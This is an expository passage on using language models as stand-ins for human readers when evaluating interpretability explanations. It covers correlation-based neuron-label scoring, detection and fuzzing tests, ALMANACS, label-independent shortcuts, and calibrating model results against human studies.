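The study of attribution graphs proposed earlier would need 240 people to test only 24 graphs. A language model can have hundreds of thousands of units, and testing a label for each with people would be far too expensive. *Beyond Top Activations* (2025) estimates that having three people per image check one neuron's label against 50,000 images costs roughly $600, and that doing this for a few thousand neurons costs up to $1 million. EleutherAI, an AI research group, puts the cost of automatically interpreting 1.5 million features of GPT-2 at $1,300 with an open language model, or $8,500 with Claude 3.5 Sonnet. At those prices, researchers can afford to test every label, but the tests are useful only if a model's answers are evidence of how people would answer.

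### Explain, simulate and score

Much of today's label scoring descends from a procedure that Bills, Cammarata and colleagues (2023), in *Language models can explain neurons in language models*, applied to all 307,200 neurons of GPT-2 XL. It used GPT-4, a much larger model, in two separate roles:

1. *Explain.* GPT-4 reads the 20 texts, out of 50,000, that activate a neuron most, and writes a short label.
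2. *Simulate.* GPT-4 receives the label and a text, and predicts the neuron's activation on each token, or word-piece.
3. *Score.* A program calculates the correlation between the predicted and the true activations.

If a is the true activation on a token, p is the predicted one, and ā and p̄ are their averages over all tokens, the score is:

r = Σ(a − ā)(p − p̄) ÷ √[Σ(a − ā)² × Σ(p − p̄)²]

A perfect prediction scores 1 and an uninformative one scores about 0. Take the invented feature "places in Japan", which also responds weakly to Seoul, and a text of five tokens:

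| | Fly | from | Seoul | to | Osaka |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| True activation | 0 | 0 | 2 | 0 | 4 |
| Predicted from "places in Japan" | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 10 |

The actual activations average 1.2 and the predictions average 2, so the score is 28 ÷ √(12.8 × 80) = 0.875. Missing Seoul lowers the score, but predicting 10 instead of 4 does not, because correlation doesn't depend on scale. Scale does matter to a reader of an attribution graph, since an edge's strength depends on the size of the activation. The broader label "cities in East Asia", with a prediction of 10 for both cities, would score 0.92.

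Most of the real labels scored poorly. In its summary of the work, OpenAI reports that just over 1,000 neurons, about one in 300, had labels that scored at least 0.8, and that most of these neurons were not very interesting.

Bills and colleagues also used human participants, partly because they worried that a label might help GPT-4 predict activations in a way that makes no sense to people. *Automated Interpretability*, a set of course notes by Atkinson and Feucht (2024), reports that people preferred the labels that scored well. This supports using the scores to choose between labels, but people's preferences, like their ratings, can't replace their predictions. The notes add that larger models were better simulators but had not reached human performance. GPT-4 was also worse than people at writing labels.

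Bills and colleagues also had a stricter test, which puts the simulated activations into the network in place of the real ones and measures how much the output changes:

ablation score = 1 − (change with simulated activations ÷ change with the neuron held at its average)

It was too expensive to use widely, so they relied mainly on correlation, which they found to be a reasonable proxy. *Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons* (2023) argues for testing whether a neuron activates on all and only the texts that its label describes, and whether it has the causal role that the label implies.

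### Label scoring in 2025 and 2026

Many researchers now ask the model yes-or-no questions. In *detection*, the model is given a feature's label and a text excerpt, and predicts whether the feature is active anywhere in the excerpt. In *fuzzing*, some tokens in the excerpt are marked, and the model judges whether those tokens fit the label.

Researchers score parts of circuits in a similar way. In *Finding Interpretable Prompt-Specific Circuits in Language Models*, Franco, Rohr and colleagues (2026) used a language model to describe about 51,000 signals that pass between components. A model then judged whether each description fitted contexts where the signal was strong better than it fitted random contexts. By this test, 63 per cent of the signals in GPT-2 small were interpretable, compared with 31 per cent in the larger Gemma-2 2B. Franco and colleagues say the test is meant to separate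 signal from noise, not to measure how good a description is.

Researchers have also used language models to group features into supernodes, a task that can take a person one to two hours per graph. Patel, Zhang and Hu (2026), in *LLMs Can Annotate Attribution Graphs*, compared groups made by GPT-5 mini with groups made by people for the same 15 graphs. They gave a language model the description of a group and ten feature descriptions, and asked which of the ten belonged to the group. It was right 66.6 per cent of the time for the human groups and 80.8 per cent for model-made groups of similar size. When asked to pick out texts that activate the group's features, it scored about 82 per cent for both kinds of group.

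This compares human and model annotators, but the reader was always a language model. Patel and colleagues repeated the test with other models as judges and got similar results. However, models may agree with one another, but not with people, about what belongs together, and only a test with human readers could rule that out.

Even a good score may not depend on the label. In *Scoring Explanations Without Reading Them*, Chen (2026) examined stored fuzzing tests for 500 random features of GPT-2 small on Neuronpedia, a public website for exploring features. The activating excerpts were 17 tokens long, and in 91.3 per cent of them the strongest activation was on the ninth token, because the software had cut the excerpt around that token. A rule that answers "yes" whenever the ninth token is marked had a balanced accuracy of 0.979, compared with 0.838 for the language models that had read the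 labels. Balanced accuracy is the average of the accuracies on activating and non-activating excerpts.

The website had not stored the marks, so Chen reconstructed them from the software's code. If the marks on non-activating excerpts were instead placed at random, the rule would score 0.880, which is not reliably better than the language models. But a second rule, which only counts the marks regardless of their position, scored 0.969.

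None of this proves that the language models used the shortcut, and they rarely followed the ninth-token rule in the few cases where it gave the wrong answer. Chen also built a test on natural text without the position cue. On this test, a small open model scored a correlation of 0.194 when given the right labels and 0.019 when given shuffled ones, so it was evidently using the labels. As in tests on people, researchers should report the score with the real labels alongside the score with a placebo (here, the shuffled labels) and the score of the best rule that ignores the labels.

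### Predicting a model's answers

*ALMANACS* (Mills, Su and colleagues, 2023) automated the whole of forward simulation by having GPT-4 predict how two smaller language models would answer yes-or-no questions. The questions covered 12 safety-related topics, such as power-seeking and hiring decisions, and had no objectively right answer, so GPT-4 could not succeed just by solving them. Each question came from a template with five blanks, and the test questions included phrases that never appeared in the training questions.

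For each test question, GPT-4 saw the ten most similar training questions and how likely the smaller model was to answer "yes" to each. In the explanation conditions, it also saw an explanation of each of those ten answers, but never one for the test question. The measure of error was the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is zero for a perfect prediction. If y is the true probability of "yes" and q is the predicted one:

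error = y × ln(y ÷ q) + (1 − y) × ln[(1 − y) ÷ (1 − q)]

Predicting 60 per cent when the truth is 80 per cent gives an error of 0.09, which is close to GPT-4's average:

| Explanation | 3-billion-parameter model | 7-billion-parameter model |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.10 | 0.08 |
| Similar question with a different answer | 0.09 | 0.08 |
| The model's own written reasoning | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| Most influential words (attention) | 0.10 | 0.08 |
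| Most influential words (integrated gradients) | 0.10 | 0.09 |

No method helped consistently. This could mean that GPT-4 can't use explanations at all, so Mills and colleagues tested it on an artificial model whose workings they knew. Giving GPT-4 a vague but true explanation reduced the error from 0.54 to 0.30, and giving it the model's weights reduced the error to 0.16. GPT-4 can therefore use a good explanation, at least of a simple model.

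Ten people then spent 40 hours each making the same kind of prediction for the smaller of the two models, on five of the topics. Overall, no explanation clearly helped them either. This agreement is encouraging, but it is weak evidence that GPT-4 can stand in for people, because two tests can easily both fail to find an effect. The results also differed on hiring decisions, where the models' written reasoning and the lists of influential words helped people but not GPT-4. GPT-4's error on that topic was only 0.02 without any explanation, so it had almost no room to improve.

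GPT-4 also predicted better than people on almost every topic and with almost every explanation. Mills and colleagues conclude that their benchmark is more likely to miss a real benefit to people than to report a false one. They recommend it as a supplement to human tests.

### Why a model's success may not carry over

A language model can do well at these tasks for reasons that don't apply to people. For example, it may share tendencies with the model it is predicting. Poché and colleagues asked language models to predict a text classifier's outputs from only a description of the task and the names of the classes. The classifier had misclassified half of the test items, so always giving the correct label would score 50 per cent. On several datasets the language models scored above 70 per cent, which means they reproduced at least 40 per cent of the classifier's errors without seeing any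 of its outputs. Some of the misclassified texts may be ambiguous, in which case people would make the same mistakes, but nobody tested people on them.

Poché and colleagues sensibly recommend using several language models as simulators. However, three of the four they tested agreed with one another on about 85 per cent of predictions, so a second or third model adds less independent evidence than a second or third person might.

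Hiding the class names behind codes such as "Class_0" stops a simulator from solving the task directly, but an explanation can then score well just by giving away the code. Poché and colleagues invented an explanation that only names the predicted class, for example by linking "Class_0" to "surgeon". It beat every real method, even though it revealed nothing about how the classifier works.

Language models can also process far more text than a person can. To annotate a single graph of about 585 features, Patel and colleagues' system processed 728,000 tokens of input, as much text as several novels. If a language model predicts interventions correctly from a graph of that size, the graph contains the information needed to do so, but a person may never find it.

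People sometimes outperform models. In *A psychophysics approach for quantitative comparison of interpretable computer vision models* (2019), people and an image model identified emotions in partly hidden pictures. People did worse than the model when they could see only 6 per cent of the pixels. With more than 45 per cent visible, they made no mistakes, while the model was right about 60 per cent of the time. The method for choosing which pixels to show also affected people's accuracy more clearly than the model's, so the model's accuracy would have been a poor measure of which method was best for people.

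### Where the substitution works

Researchers can reasonably use a model to rank explanations if people would rank them in roughly the same order, even if the model is much more or less accurate than they are. *Use-Case-Grounded Simulations for Explanation Evaluation* (2022) checked this with 80 people per task, 20 for each kind of explanation. The simulated users did better with explanations that helped people than with those that didn't.

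Vision researchers have similar evidence. Zimmermann and colleagues needed about 30 people for every unit in their 2023 study. In 2024, Zimmermann and two co-authors replaced the participant with a measure of image similarity, choosing whichever new image was more similar to the strongly activating references, and reported that the measure's scores correlated well with people's. Because the measure tracks the human task, it also shares that task's weaknesses, such as the shortcut of matching fish with fish. *Linear Explanations for Individual Neurons* (2024) instead tests written labels by having an image-and-text model predict a unit's activation from them.

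A ranking can hold on average but be unreliable for single cases. *Leakage-Adjusted Simulatability* (2020) scored each explanation +1 if it turned a simulator's wrong prediction into a right one, −1 if it did the reverse, and 0 otherwise. Explanations that scored +1 or −1 with a model as the simulator tended to score closer to 0 with humans.

Screening test items is a safer use, because a mistake means losing only one item. If a language model answers a question correctly without the graph, as it surely would if asked about the capital of California, the question probably tests general knowledge and researchers can drop it. Models can also find ambiguous wording before any participant sees it. But researchers shouldn't discard an explanation merely because it didn't help a model. In *ALMANACS*, that would have meant discarding the explanations that helped people with hiring decisions.

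### Checking the model against people

Anyone who wants to make a claim about human readers can test a random sample of the explanations on people and use the result to correct the model's figures. People and the model should answer the same questions, with and without the explanation, so that the comparison is between gains and not between accuracies. Then:

estimated human gain = model's gain on all explanations + average of (human gain − model gain) on the sample

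Suppose a language model gains an average of 12 points across 1,000 attribution graphs. On a random sample of 50 of them, it gains 13 points and people gain 5. The estimate for people on all 1,000 graphs is 12 + (5 − 13) = 4 points. If the difference between human and model gains has a standard deviation of 15 points across graphs, the standard error is 15 ÷ √50, or about 2 points. The model's answers make the estimate more precise only if this difference varies less than the human gains do. Otherwise, the researcher could report the human results alone.

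The study with human participants has to be large enough to reveal a disagreement with the model's results. With 20 people per group and the assumptions used earlier (18 answers per person and a correlation of 0.05), a comparison of two groups can reliably detect only differences of about 13 points or more. The study also has to include explanations that didn't help the model, since they may still help people.

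Such checks are now affordable for feature labels. The 2026 version of *Beyond Top Activations* reduces the cost from $600 to about $2.20 per label by choosing inputs more cleverly, with three raters and 180 inputs for each neuron. The expected error in the correlation is around 25 per cent, or around 20 per cent if an image-and-text model supplies a first guess that the raters' answers then correct. Predictions from whole graphs will cost much more, because each person has to study the graph first. Researchers also have to repeat the check whenever they switch to a newer simulator, because it may be able to give the right answers without the explanation that its predecessor needed.
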